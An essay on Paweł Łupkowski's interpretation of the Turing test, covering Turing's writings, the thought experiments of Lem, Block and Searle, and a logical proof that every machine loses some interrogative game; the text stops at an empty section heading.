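# Paweł Łupkowski on machine intelligence and the adequacy of the Turing test

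## What Turing proposed and how Łupkowski reads it

Paweł Łupkowski is a logician and cognitive scientist at Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań who has written about the Turing test since the mid-2000s. He holds that passing the test is worthwhile but neither defines intelligence nor proves that the machine has any.

In the Turing test, a judge uses only typed questions to try to tell whether the respondent is a human or a machine. The British mathematician Alan Turing published it in 1950, and philosophers have argued ever since about what a pass would show. Some take it as a definition of intelligence, and a bad one. Others treat it as a source of evidence, and a few doubt that Turing meant anyone to run it. Łupkowski complains that many critics attack a popular image of the test or, at best, the 1950 paper read alone. He therefore goes through everything Turing wrote or said on the subject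 between 1948 and 1953: a laboratory report, the 1950 paper, talks and broadcasts, and a chapter on computers and games. He first did this at length in *Test Turinga* (2010), a Polish book based on his doctoral thesis. He returned to the subject in *Straw Man Fallacy of the Complete Conversation System Claim*, a paper in the journal *Diametros* that was published online in August 2024 and is dated 2025.

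### The game and its rules

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with one about a parlour game. In this "imitation game", a man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who questions both in writing and has to work out which is which. The man tries to make the interrogator answer wrongly, while the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

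Łupkowski works with a smaller game, which has one judge and one respondent. Turing mentioned it in the same paper under the name *viva voce*, the oral examination that shows whether a pupil understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In the 2010 book Łupkowski notes that Turing spoke only of this kind of game after 1950, and concludes that the third player can go without harm to the test. He lists the rules roughly as follows:

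1. The judge and the respondent cannot see or hear each other, and handwriting is out too.
2. The judge asks and the respondent answers. The judge may also set out a problem before asking about it, or comment on an answer.
3. Any topic is open. When the philosopher Richard Braithwaite wondered in 1952 whether he could ask a machine what it had had for breakfast, Turing told him he could ask anything.
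4. The respondent tries to answer as a human would. A machine may use tricks to this end, such as waiting before it replies or making spelling mistakes.
5. The judge should not be an expert on machines.
6. The test is statistical. Each judge gives a verdict many times over, and some of the respondents really are human, so that nobody can play safe by answering "machine" every time.

Turing's own sample dialogue contains a trick of this sort. The interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and after half a minute the respondent answers 105621, which is 100 too low.

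Another item on Łupkowski's list, that Turing wanted to begin with yes-or-no questions and move on to richer ones as machines improved, has weaker support. Turing did write that he was supposing "for the present" that the questions were yes-or-no, but he was answering an objection from mathematical logic, where this restriction makes the logical result easier to state. The remark is hard to read as a plan to change the test over time.

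The two-player version also has a drawback that Łupkowski does not take into account. Turing's original question included a benchmark, which was how often the interrogator misidentifies the players when they are a man and a woman. Jack Copeland's 2004 introduction to Turing's paper treats the man-and-woman game as part of the scoring for this reason. Without that game, the rules contain no pass mark, and Łupkowski lists among his open questions how many trials a respondent needs, how long each should last and what share of wrong verdicts would count as a pass.

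Many writers fill the gap with Turing's prediction that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the correct identification after five minutes of questioning. Łupkowski objects that this was a forecast, and that Turing was not firmly committed to it, since in 1952 he said a machine would need at least a hundred years to stand a chance with no questions barred.

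### "Grade A" machines and a game of chess

Łupkowski's best evidence that Turing offered no definition comes from *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?*, a BBC radio discussion between Turing, Newman and colleagues, broadcast in January 1952. Asked to define thinking, Turing said that he did not want to and saw no need to agree on a definition. If he had to give one, he could say little more than that thinking was "a sort of buzzing that went on inside my head". He thought it more important to separate the properties of a brain worth discussing from those that were not, such as its cold-porridge consistency. He then proposed his test and suggested calling machines that pass it "Grade A" machines. He said that one could call it a test of whether a machine thinks, but that this would beg the question.

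This is strong evidence against the definitional reading. Łupkowski also relies on Turing's later remark in the broadcast that asking whether machines could pass was "not the same" as asking whether they think. The rest of Turing's sentence supports Łupkowski less, because it calls the first question "near enough for our present purpose", which is how one describes a substitute. Turing would have had no reason to say how close the two questions were if he had wanted to keep them well apart.

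The other main piece of evidence is a chess experiment from Turing's 1948 report "Intelligent Machinery". It uses a "paper machine", a person who carries out written rules with pencil and paper. A weak chess player, C, plays from a separate room against either another weak player or the paper machine, and has to tell which. Turing thought C might find this quite difficult, and said the setup was an idealised form of an experiment he had done.

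Łupkowski (2019), in *Turing's 1948 'Paper Chess Machine' Test*, compares this chess test with the later test and finds the same arrangement: a hidden opponent, one game at a time, and a judge too weak at chess to recognise the machine by expertise. He argues from this that Turing had tried out the setting before writing the 1950 paper, though he admits that any influence on the final form of the test is speculation. The comparison does show that Turing cared about imitating what a brain does, regardless of its internal structure, and that he thought of the game as something people could play.

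The chess game may not keep the test clear of claims about intelligence. Turing opened the 1948 report by asking whether machinery could show intelligent behaviour, and he placed the game in a final section entitled "Intelligence as an Emotional Concept". Temtsin and Bartneck (2026), in *Turing's First Imitation Game*, take the experiment as his affirmative answer to the opening question. They also argue that the game shows a human approximating a machine, since weaker players rely more on searching through possible moves and less on recognising familiar positions, which makes a rather poor human player behave more like the machine. They add that C's difficulty in telling the human from the machine would not establish that the machine was intelligent. That caution fits Łupkowski's reading, but their view that Turing was answering a question about intelligent behaviour fits it less well.

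### What a pass is evidence for

Łupkowski uses a distinction from psychology, which he credits to Donald Hebb, to explain what the test measures if it does not define intelligence. Hebb's distinction is between three senses of the word. Intelligence A is an organism's inborn potential to learn and adapt. Intelligence B is the ability a person shows in behaviour, which grows out of both that potential and the environment. Intelligence C is the score on a particular test. Łupkowski places the Turing test under C. On his reading, a machine that passes has earned a certain score, and "Grade A", which is unrelated to Hebb's A, is a name for the machines that have earned it. He argues that critics who object that a machine could pass without real intelligence are treating the test as an operational definition of A or B.

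In his 2010 book, Łupkowski quotes the Polish psychologist Edward Nęcka on how the three categories in this classification are related. Tests detect part of B, but scores also vary for other reasons, such as fear of being judged or being bad at tests. On this account, C is an imperfect sign of B. Classifying the Turing test as C therefore leaves open how good a sign of B a pass is, and we cannot simply apply to machines what psychologists have learnt from people.

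Łupkowski took up that question in 2010, drawing on two American philosophers. James Moor had argued in 1976 that the test supplies inductive evidence that a computer thinks. Nobody has direct access to another person's mental states. We see how other people behave, form a theory that they think, and confirm or revise it as we see more. Moor saw no clear reason why we could not use the same method to learn that a computer thinks.

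Douglas Stalker replied that this leaves out a step. It tells us that we explain other people's behaviour by their thinking, and does not tell us why their behaviour should count as evidence of a mental life in the first place. Stalker's answer was that we accept the theory because it is the best explanation we have. Reasoning of that kind is abductive: it gives us reason to suspect that a hypothesis is true because it would explain what we observed. Łupkowski accepts the correction and puts the case for a machine, A, in three lines:

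> A passes the Turing test.
> If A is intelligent, then A passes the Turing test.
> So there are grounds to suspect that A is intelligent.

This inference would be a fallacy as a deduction, since something else might explain the pass, but it can be good reasoning as abduction. Its strength then depends on how well rival explanations account for the pass. Stalker supports the abductive reading, yet his reply to Moor is titled "Why Machines Can't Think". The schema allows that conclusion, because if the program explains the answers better than intelligence does, there is less reason to suspect that the machine is intelligent. Łupkowski also notes that logicians disagree about abduction. Some think it only generates hypotheses, while others, apparently including Stalker, think it also ranks them. On the first view, a pass only makes the machine's intelligence a hypothesis to investigate.

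The second line needs a restriction too. Turing himself allowed that a machine might do something that "ought to be described as thinking" and yet fail the test because its thinking was so unlike a man's, so an intelligent machine need not pass. Łupkowski partly sees this, for he says in passing that intelligence, "or at least some kind of it", implies the ability to pass. Adding "humanlike" before "intelligent" makes the premise plausible and narrows the conclusion to match.

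### From grounds for suspicion to no verdict

Łupkowski has given different accounts of how much we can conclude from a pass. In the introduction to the 2010 book, he writes that if a judge takes the machine for a human, we have grounds to state that it is intelligent. In the first chapter, where he gives the three-line argument, he claims only that we have grounds to suspect this. In 2019 he wrote that a pass gives "good reasons to believe" that the agent "thinks" (the scare quotes are his), and again appealed to abduction.

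The 2025 paper instead advises against interpreting success in the test as intelligence, or treating the successful machine as a thinking machine, until we agree on a definition of thinking suitable for machines. The paper cites neither Moor's 1976 article nor Stalker's reply to it.

The abductive argument needs the premise that a thinking machine would pass the test. If we cannot say what thinking is well enough to apply the word to a machine, it is unclear how we could know that premise is true. The 2025 condition therefore casts doubt even on the grounds for suspicion, so the two positions can't be reconciled just by saying that a careful person might suspect that a machine thinks without concluding that it does.

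The earlier position looks better. Moor's starting point was that people credit one another with thought all the time without an agreed definition. Łupkowski would have to explain why we need one before crediting machines with thought. Turing doesn't support that requirement. He said in 1952 that we need not agree on a definition *at all*, and "until we agree" is Łupkowski's addition.

### Did Turing propose a test of intelligence?

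Of Turing's texts, the 1950 paper is the best known and the hardest to reconcile with Łupkowski's view that Turing wanted only to name a class of machines. In it Turing wrote of "the proposed criterion" and, two pages later, of "our criterion for 'thinking'". Łupkowski quotes Turing's remark that the original question is "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but on the same page Turing said that "we cannot altogether abandon" it, because people would disagree about whether the substitute was appropriate. Copeland sensibly distinguishes a definition from a criterion. A definition would have to cover every case of thinking, and Turing said outright that a thinking machine might fail the test. A criterion can be merely a sufficient condition, so that anything that passes the test thinks but failing it shows nothing either way. Copeland also quotes Turing's friend Robin Gandy, who remembered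 the paper as propaganda meant to persuade people that computers were capable of behaviour that must be considered intelligent, which is also hard to reconcile with Łupkowski's view.

The philosopher Diane Proudfoot goes further and argues that Turing did propose a test of intelligence. She starts from the section of the 1948 report that contains the chess game, where Turing wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. She takes this as a claim about the concept of intelligence. Intelligence would then be like colour or beauty, where part of having the property is producing a certain response in a normal observer. On her reading, a machine thinks if, in the actual world and with no limit on topics, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in the imitation game. This explains why Turing built the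 game around the interrogator's mistakes instead of setting the machine a list of problems, and why he thought he could replace the question of whether machines can think with one about the game. Her case is weakest in its heavy reliance on the word "emotional" in the section's title, which other scholars take as a warning about prejudice against machines.

Two other readings are more favourable to Łupkowski, and he cites both without choosing between them. In *Machines will think* (2020), Gonçalves concludes that Turing's game can only have been a thought experiment, rather than an actual experiment to decide if a machine is intelligent. He argues that Turing devised it during a controversy with scientists such as the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. He kept to that view in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024). Turing's remarks in 1950 support it, since he considered trying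 the game on existing computers and replied that he was asking about imaginable ones. The chess trials of 1948 and the instructions for juries in 1952 are evidence against it, and Łupkowski needs that evidence because he values the test as something people can carry out. Gonçalves also holds that Turing addressed the question of thinking, with the bold hypothesis that thinking machines will exist.

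Shlomo Danziger comes closest to Łupkowski's conclusion. He denies that the imitation game was a test for intelligence and describes it as a technological aspiration. He argues that no machine can count as intelligent in a society prejudiced against machines, but that this attitude might change as machines come to play the game well. Turing did predict that by the end of the century educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. But he also opened the 1950 paper by calling it absurd to use a Gallup poll to settle whether machines can think, and Proudfoot fairly asks how Turing could then have left the matter to public opinion.

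On balance, Łupkowski is right that Turing gave no definition, but Turing did offer a criterion, or something he thought close to one. This bears on the charge that critics of the test have attacked a straw man. Ned Block and John Searle each imagine a system that would pass without understanding a word, and such a case, if it holds up, counts against a sufficient condition as much as against a definition.

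## The thought experiments of Block and Searle, and his reply

The American philosophers Ned Block and John Searle each imagined a mindless machine that passes the Turing test. Łupkowski finds the same idea in two earlier texts and groups all four as the "Complete Conversation System Claim". A complete conversation system is an imagined machine that has a suitable reply prepared for every possible input and recognises inputs by form alone. The critics argue that if such a machine would pass the test, then passing cannot show that a machine is intelligent.

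### Four machines

The earliest version appears briefly in the preface to *Automata Studies*, a collection that the mathematician Claude Shannon and the computer scientist John McCarthy edited in 1956. Łupkowski quotes their complaint that "the Turing definition of thinking" would in principle allow a machine with a complete set of arbitrarily chosen responses to all possible stimuli. For each situation, "including past history", the machine would look up the right response in a kind of dictionary. Shannon and McCarthy thought it would satisfy Turing's definition without doing what we usually call thinking.

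In his book *Summa technologiae*, the Polish writer Stanisław Lem imagined a gramophone the size of a planet, or of the universe, that holds recorded answers to all possible questions. The sound pattern of a question starts the right record. Lem added that the designer would have to record whole sequences of conversation as well as single answers. He asked whether judging a machine's consciousness by its behaviour would force us to say, falsely, that the gramophone is conscious.

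In 1980 Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing, which he cannot read. A rule book in English tells him how to match Chinese symbols with one another by their shapes. People outside pass in questions, and he follows the rules to hand back answers that they cannot tell from a native speaker's, though he still doesn't understand any Chinese.

Block's machine, the fourth, is the most fully worked out, and philosophers generally credited him with the whole line of argument. In *Some historical remarks on Block's "Aunt Bubbles" argument*, Łupkowski (2006) credited Lem with the first formulation, which he dates to 1963, fifteen years before Block's first sketch. However, Shannon and McCarthy wrote seven years before Lem, and the 2025 paper quotes them without noting that Lem was therefore not the first.

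Lem also fits poorly with the other three. Picha (2021), in *The Gramophone*, argues that Lem described the machine in order to dismiss it, because he accepted the unrestricted Turing test and thought the gramophone would fail it. A judge could tell it a joke, see whether it understood, and later ask it to recall the joke and sum it up. A gramophone with every possible conversation recorded could pass this test, so Lem's objection must rest on the number of recordings.

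### Aunt Bubbles

Block, in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, a chapter from 1995, builds his machine as a tree of conversations:

1. Fix the length of the test, say at one hour. People can type only so fast and a keyboard has only so many keys, so there are finitely many things a judge could type in that time.
2. List every possible opening by the judge, and call these A₁ to Aₙ.
3. Write one sensible reply, B, to each opening. The programmers may find this easier if they imitate a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bubbles, whose nephew has brought her to the teletype room. To "Explain general relativity" she might answer, "Ask my nephew, he's the professor."
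4. Under each B, list everything the judge could type next in the time left. These are the Cs. Write one reply, D, to each of them that makes sense given the A and B before it.
5. Carry on until every branch has used up its hour.

During the test, the machine finds the judge's message in the tree, sends the reply stored beneath it and waits at that point for the next message. It can also answer typing errors and gibberish, because the tree includes them. The machine does as well as Aunt Bubbles would, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a jukebox".

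The tree branches only where the judge types, because the machine needs just one reply each time. Suppose the judge types 3,000 characters in the hour on a keyboard with 30 symbols. Each character multiplies the number of possible strings by 30, giving 30³⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁴³¹. By the 55th character, the number already exceeds the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* cites a calculation by Drew McDermott, based on different assumptions, that a table for 50 conversational exchanges would have about 10²²²⁷⁸ nodes. Block agrees that his machine is "too big to exist", but holds that it only has to be conceivable, since he is attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence.

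### The argument and Łupkowski's two replies

The argument that Łupkowski finds in all four texts runs roughly like this:

1. A complete conversation system would pass the Turing test.
2. It would do so by recognising the form of each input and retrieving a reply that somebody had prepared.
3. A machine that works in this way is not intelligent.
4. So a machine can pass the Turing test without being intelligent.

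Critics conclude that the test embodies a mistaken idea of intelligence. Łupkowski replies that they are attacking a straw man, because Turing never offered the test as a definition. He also denies that judging by behaviour is a defect. He says that Turing meant the test to work that way, and that nobody has offered a better one that people can carry out.

### Is the target a straw man?

The charge fits Shannon and McCarthy, who used the word "definition". It also partly fits Block's 1995 chapter, where Block says that Turing wanted to define intelligence and that, on this definition, anything is intelligent if and only if it can pass the test. A page later, though, Block says that Turing gave up the "only if" and treated passing as a sufficient condition.

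That accusation is much harder to make against Block's 1981 paper, *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. Block starts from what he calls a popular reading of Turing, on which being intelligent is nothing more than passing the test. He objects that this treats a measuring instrument as infallible, and then repairs the view. A system might pass by accident or fail for an irrelevant reason, so he replaces the actual pass with a disposition to pass. Judges might be prejudiced against machines, or as gullible as the people who confided in ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. He therefore drops the judge and requires sensible replies to whatever anyone might say, granting for the sake of argument that someone could define "sensible". Finally, people who are paralysed, or who would rather look stupid, are intelligent without being disposed to show it, so he replaces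 the disposition with a capacity.

He calls the result the "neo-Turing Test conception", on which intelligence, or at any rate conversational intelligence, is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of verbal stimuli. He then introduces the machine, which has this capacity and, he says, the intelligence of a toaster. Before attacking the view, Block gave it several advantages that its supporters had not thought to claim.

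If Łupkowski answers that the improved view is still not Turing's, it is hard to see what he and Block disagree about, apart from how to read Turing. Block concludes that being able to pass the test is not the same as being intelligent. Łupkowski ought to agree, since he classes the result as a score on a particular test.

Łupkowski's case would be stronger if he rested it on the difference between claims about meaning and claims about evidence, instead of on Turing's refusal to define thinking. An imaginary counterexample is enough to refute a claim about what a word means or what a concept contains, but it does much less damage to a claim about evidence. Footprints in the snow are good evidence that somebody walked past, even though we can imagine a machine that stamps footprints. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates these claims and presents Turing as offering probabilistic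 support for the hypothesis that a machine is intelligent. Turing's forecast concerned computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹, which could not hold even a tiny part of Block's tree. If Turing was asking about machines that people might build, Block's example barely affects his question.

### Searle's target and his rule book

In Searle's case, the charge has another difficulty, which Łupkowski himself set out in 2010. Searle was arguing against "strong AI", the thesis that running the right program is enough to give a computer a mind. He was responding to a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about simple stories, such as one about ordering a hamburger in a restaurant. It could answer even when the story didn't state the relevant fact. Searle denied that the program understood the stories or explained how people understand them.

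Łupkowski argues against Searle by quoting a sentence in which Searle calls the Turing test "unashamedly behavioristic and operationalistic". That sentence comes on the seventh page of an eight-page article, and Searle's argument against strong AI would be no weaker without it. Łupkowski's complaint is fairer as a criticism of the many writers who, as he noted in 2010, regard the Chinese Room as the best criticism of the Turing test.

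In the 2025 paper Łupkowski grants that arguments of this type may be useful to someone who disputes strong AI or the computational model of mind. He is right about Searle's argument but far too generous to the others. A look-up table's lack of intelligence shows nothing about programs that work differently. Block himself says that if we ever make an intelligent machine, we will presumably give it mechanisms for learning and solving problems, and its intelligence will then be its own. In a note he also disagrees with Searle, who had used a similar example against every theory that treats thinking as symbol manipulation. Block thinks that some systems in which a little person manipulates symbols would be intelligent, depending on whether the causal relations among their states mirror those among ours.

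Łupkowski's description of the room, in which "all the responses are already coded in the book", makes this disagreement easy to miss. Searle never says that they are. He speaks of programmers becoming very good at writing programs, and under his sample rule, the person composes an answer by taking a sign from one basket and putting it after a sign from another. As Picha points out, the gramophone works with whole sentences while the Chinese Room works with signs for words, so the room needs a much smaller stock. A list of stored answers is one possible rule book, though a very inefficient one, but Searle's argument is supposed to work for any program.

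The second premise of the shared argument is therefore false of the Chinese Room, at least as Searle describes it. One could fix the premise by saying only that the system follows formal rules, but the third premise would then have to say that nothing that merely follows formal rules is intelligent, which defenders of strong AI deny. Most people will readily agree that a jukebox isn't intelligent, but they don't have the same reason to accept Searle's claim about programs in general. Grouping the two machines together makes his claim seem more plausible, but it still needs its own argument.

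### Performance, competence and the search for a better test

Łupkowski defends judging by behaviour in reply to Block's 1995 remark that the test "focuses on performance rather than on competence". Performance is what a system does. Competence, as Block uses the word, is idealised performance, or what the system could do without limits on memory and motivation. Given unlimited memory and an overwhelming desire to pass, a human being could perhaps go on conversing forever, whereas the Aunt Bubbles machine would stop when its tree ran out. Block does not think this difference saves behaviourism, because to state it the behaviourist would have to distinguish the mechanisms of thought from those of memory and motivation.

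In his 2010 book Łupkowski objects that Block in a sense contradicts himself, since Block admits that performance is evidence of competence. There is no contradiction, because evidence can mislead. Block gave a good example in 1981. Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once, White against one and Black against the other, and relays each grandmaster's moves to the other. His play is brilliant, but it isn't evidence of his intelligence. We can know this and still take good chess as evidence of intelligence in players whose method we have no reason to suspect.

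The challenge to produce a better test is more serious. Łupkowski considers two candidates meant to be harder than Turing's. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad ranks tests on a five-step scale, from models of isolated abilities (t1) through Turing's game (T2) to a system that matches us down to its electrons (T5). He favours T3, the Total Turing Test, in which a robot must be indistinguishable from a person in everything it does. His reason is that symbols get their meaning at least partly from interaction with the world, which a machine that only exchanges text lacks.

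Paul Schweizer thinks even this is too easy. He argues that we credit individual people with intelligence because we know what humans as a species have achieved, including languages, tools and games. His Truly Total Turing Test therefore applies to a type of cognitive architecture, and a type passes if systems of that type could build up a comparable record over time. Once a type has passed, we can use the ordinary tests on its individual members.

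Łupkowski objects to Harnad's and Schweizer's tests on practical grounds. Harnad does not say what belongs to the whole of human behaviour, and either test would have to cover so much that nobody could use it for research. This objection seems fair, especially against Schweizer's test, which might take centuries. A machine passes another test, the Lovelace Test, if it reliably produces something that its own designers cannot explain. Łupkowski found this test much more interesting than Harnad's and Schweizer's in 2010, but in 2025 he also puts it among the proposals that are far from performable.

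None of this answers Block, because a counterexample doesn't need to come with a replacement test. If somebody's definition of life implied that paper clips were alive, he says, we could reject it without having a better one. Harnad's test is harder, but it is still a test of behaviour, so it wouldn't help against Block either. He argues that an intelligent being could have senses that deliver finitely many signals in a given time. Programmers could in principle list these signals, just as they list typed sentences, and run a whole robot from a table.

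The obvious alternative is to look inside the machine. Łupkowski answers with an argument by the philosopher Christopher Cherniak, which he takes from a book by Larry Crockett. Cherniak argued in 1988 that a program modelling the whole human mind would be enormous, with many interconnected branches, and would consist largely of rough procedures hastily put together. He compared what was known of the mind with the most elaborate software of his day, written for the American missile defence programme, and concluded that not even the makers of a program that modelled the mind could understand it as a whole. If so, we would still need tests that treat the system as a black box.

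Cherniak's point supports keeping such tests, but it doesn't show that they are enough. We can find out whether a program is a list of stored answers without understanding it completely, just as we can discover that Jones is copying his moves without understanding the chess. Partial knowledge of how a machine works can rule out some explanations of its success, and Łupkowski's own account of what a pass shows gives him a reason to want that knowledge.

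### Stored answers as a rival explanation

In 2010 Łupkowski's positive answer to Lem, Block and Searle was the abductive argument that intelligence would explain a pass. This avoids the charge that he is defining anything, but Block's machine, with its store of prepared answers, would also explain a pass perfectly well. Łupkowski had rejected the machine as a counterexample to a definition, but against the abductive argument it is a competing hypothesis.

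Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, replies to the argument from the full-sized machine. He treats the test as an interactive proof, an exchange in which a questioner becomes convinced of something, with only a small chance of error, by asking questions that the other side cannot predict. Unlike Łupkowski, he accepts the test as a criterion of intelligence for the sake of argument. He adds the condition that the machine's storage must not grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block's tree breaks this condition, and the universe is too small to hold a tree for anything but a very short test. In a sentence that Łupkowski quotes, Shieber says he has not shown the test to be sufficient, only that "Block's argument against its sufficiency fails".

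Block had already answered a similar proposal from Daniel Dennett in 1981, replying that anyone who puts a condition on how the machine works has conceded that behaviour alone does not settle whether it is intelligent. This is correct as a point against behaviourism, but someone who wants evidence about real machines concedes little by accepting it, because nobody needs to open a machine to know that it doesn't contain 10⁴⁴³¹ strings. Shieber's reply is therefore more useful to Łupkowski than the straw man charge. It holds whatever Turing intended, and it rules out a rival explanation that the abductive argument has to rule out.

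It doesn't remove all of them. In 1981 Block also suggested a hybrid that combined a fairly small number of conversation trees with a bag of tricks like ELIZA's. Such a machine would not have to be perfect, since people misread questions, get bored and wander off the subject. In 1991 he was a referee at a contest at the Boston Computer Museum, where five of ten judges classified one such bag of tricks, a variant of ELIZA, as human. The program's official topic was "whimsical conversation", and Block reports that most of the judges, who knew little about computers, had no idea how to ask a tricky question.

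For a short test with judges like these, tricks explain a pass at least as well as intelligence does. Longer tests and more skilful judges make that explanation less likely. This counts against Turing's rule, as Łupkowski reconstructs it, that the judge should not be an expert on machines. Block mentions another rival explanation, a computer that works out what a particular person would type by simulating every particle in that person's body. Its storage would not have to grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, so Shieber's condition would not exclude it. But it is much less obvious that this machine lacks intelligence, and Block admits that he has not fully argued the point.

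Łupkowski argues from logic, rather than from size, that a complete conversation system is impossible in principle, however much storage it has.

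## The proof that every machine can lose

The argument comes from *Turing Interrogative Games* (2011), which Łupkowski wrote with the logician Andrzej Wiśniewski, his former doctoral supervisor. They define a strict form of the Turing test and prove that, in some languages, every machine loses at least one game. In the 2025 paper, Łupkowski uses this result against the machines of Lem, Block and Searle. The proof works if we add a premise that the 2025 summary leaves out. But it concerns machines that must answer correctly for as long as the judge chooses to continue, which Block's machine doesn't have to do.

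### Turing's "mathematical objection"

Turing discussed a similar limit in his 1950 paper. In the 1930s Kurt Gödel, Turing and others had proved that there are things no machine working by fixed rules can do. For example, no program can work out, for every program, whether that program will ever halt. Turing accepted that any given machine would therefore answer some questions wrongly or never answer them. According to the "mathematical objection", human minds have no such limit, so machines cannot match them.

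Turing replied that people had asserted, without proof, that human minds escape this limit. He added that we give wrong answers too often ourselves to be very pleased when a machine does. He also argued that anyone who gets a wrong answer from a machine has beaten only that machine, and another might answer the same question correctly. Gödel, by contrast, claimed in 1939 that machines could never replace mathematicians, as the philosopher Wilfried Sieg recounts. In 1972 he was still exploring whether people might find ever stronger axioms by a method that was not mechanical.

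In the 2010 book, Łupkowski hopes to avoid some of this dispute, because he thinks nobody can yet settle whether the human mind works by algorithms. He treats the test as a system of questions and answers, and uses the branch of logic that studies such systems.

### The rules of the game

A Turing Interrogative Game has two players, an interrogator and a machine. In each round the interrogator sets a condition and asks a question. In an example Łupkowski takes from Turing's paper, the condition is a chess position with three pieces on the board, and the question is "What do you play?" The machine must give a correct answer, meaning one that resolves the question in view of the condition, whether or not it is true. What counts as correct is settled before the game begins, without input from the machine.

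The machine loses a round if it outputs anything other than a correct answer, or outputs nothing. If it loses one round, it loses the game. Every game has a finite number of rounds, but there is no maximum. The interrogator decides when to stop, and may use any question and any condition.

The theorem relies on a few technical terms:

- A direct answer gives exactly the information that the question calls for. In an example from Wiśniewski's *Semantics of Questions*, somebody wants to know everyone who likes Mary. "John likes Mary" falls short, because others may like her too, while "Only John likes Mary" is a direct answer, even if it is false.
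- A question-resolving algorithm takes a question and a condition and, where it gives an output, returns a correct answer. On some inputs it may run forever. Each machine has access to a finite number of these algorithms.
- A set is recursively enumerable if some program can list its members one after another, even if the list never ends.
- A question is effective if it has at least one direct answer and its direct answers form a recursively enumerable set.
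- An omega-question has infinitely many direct answers, which one can number 1, 2, 3 and so on.

The language also contains a special reply meaning "there is no correct answer", for cases where no direct answer meets the condition.

### The theorem and its proof

Suppose that the language of the game contains at least one omega-question that is not effective. Then the interrogator can extend any game that a machine has won into a game that the machine loses. The proof goes roughly like this:

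1. Take an omega-question, Q, that is not effective. No program can list all its direct answers.
2. Run the machine's algorithms on Q with every possible condition, doing a little of each computation in turn so that none holds up the rest. Write down the outputs as they appear. This procedure lists every answer the machine could ever give to Q, so those answers form a recursively enumerable set.
3. A question-resolving algorithm never returns an incorrect answer. Everything on the list is therefore a direct answer to Q or the special reply. Cross out the special reply.
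4. If the list now contained every direct answer to Q, the procedure would be the program that step 1 rules out. So there is some direct answer, β, that the machine never gives to Q under any condition.
5. The interrogator asks Q and sets a condition for which β is the only correct answer. The machine gives no output and loses.

The last step requires that such a condition exists. The assumptions in the 2025 paper guarantee that every condition has a correct answer, but not that every answer is correct under some condition. If a second answer were also correct, the machine might avoid losing by giving that one. Łupkowski supplies the missing premise in his 2010 book, writing that one can always choose the conditions so that a particular direct answer is the right one. This premise seems safe to assume in a game where the interrogator may set any condition.

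A machine can still lose after its designers add an algorithm that produces β, because there will be some other answer it can't produce. Łupkowski points out that for every answer there may be some machine that can produce it, which agrees with Turing's remark that we can only triumph over one machine at a time.

### Which programs never halt?

The halting problem provides an example. We can number all computer programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and list the ones that halt by running them all side by side and noting each one as it stops. But we cannot list the ones that never halt. If we had such a list, we could find out whether any given program halts by running it while watching the list, since the program would eventually either stop or appear there. No general method for finding this out exists.

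Suppose the interrogator asks, "Which program never halts?" On the usual understanding, the direct answers are "Program 1 never halts", "Program 2 never halts" and so on, whether or not they are true. Anyone could continue that list, so the question is effective and the theorem does not apply to it.

To get a question that is not effective, we must count only the *true* sentences of this form as direct answers. The interrogator then picks a program by number and requires the answer to be about that program. If the program runs forever, the correct answer is that it never halts. If it halts, the machine should reply that there is no correct answer.

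The machine can identify every program that halts by running it until it stops. It can also identify some programs that never halt, such as one whose only instruction is to go back to the start. But it cannot identify all of them, and when the interrogator asks about one of the others, k, the machine computes forever. A machine that always answered "never halts" would be right about k, but it would lose as soon as the interrogator asked about a program that halts.

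The stipulation is artificial, and we don't need it to show that every machine can lose. "Does program n halt?" is an ordinary question with two direct answers. If a correct answer has to be true, every machine fails on this question for some n. But this is just the mathematical objection Turing had already considered.

### Harrah's theorem

Łupkowski expects a language to contain omega-questions that are not effective because of a theorem that the logician David Harrah published in 1969. Harrah considered a collection of questions that a program can list, each with infinitely many direct answers that a program can also list. He proved that some set of sentences is not the set of direct answers to any of these questions. Wiśniewski and Jerzy Pogonowski extended the theorem in 2010 to allow questions with finitely many answers.

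The extended theorem uses recursive sets. A set of sentences is recursive if a program can decide whether any given sentence belongs to it. The version in Łupkowski's book applies to a language whose sentences form an infinite recursive set, and in which every infinite recursive set of sentences is the set of direct answers to some question. For such a language, either no program can list the omega-questions, or at least one omega-question is not effective. Łupkowski assumes that the language of the test meets these conditions and that a program can list its omega-questions, so at least one of them is not effective. He admits that these assumptions are strong, but says that they guarantee the machine considerable abilities.

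We can prove a result of this kind with a diagonal argument. If a single program could list all the omega-questions and, for each of them, all the direct answers, we could use it to build a set of sentences, X. We put all the sentences of the language in order and go through the questions one by one. For each question, we find a direct answer that comes later in the order than every sentence we have already dealt with. We leave that answer out of X, along with any sentences we skipped to reach it, and put in the sentence that follows it. X is infinite, and a program can decide what belongs to it, but it differs from the set of direct answers to every question on the list. This contradicts the assumption that every infinite recursive set of sentences is the set of direct answers to some omega-question.

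The argument needs one program that works for all the questions. The 2010 book states the theorem in terms of whether each question has its own program, and on that reading the theorem is false. There are only as many recursive sets as whole numbers, so we could let the answers to the nth omega-question be the members of the nth infinite recursive set. Every omega-question would then be effective, and every infinite recursive set would be the answer set of some question.

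Łupkowski's conclusion holds despite this gap. If a machine never lost a game, we could list the direct answers to any question by running the machine on it under every condition. The machine would then be the single program that the diagonal argument rules out. So every machine loses some game in such a language, even if each question taken separately is effective.

### The dilemma

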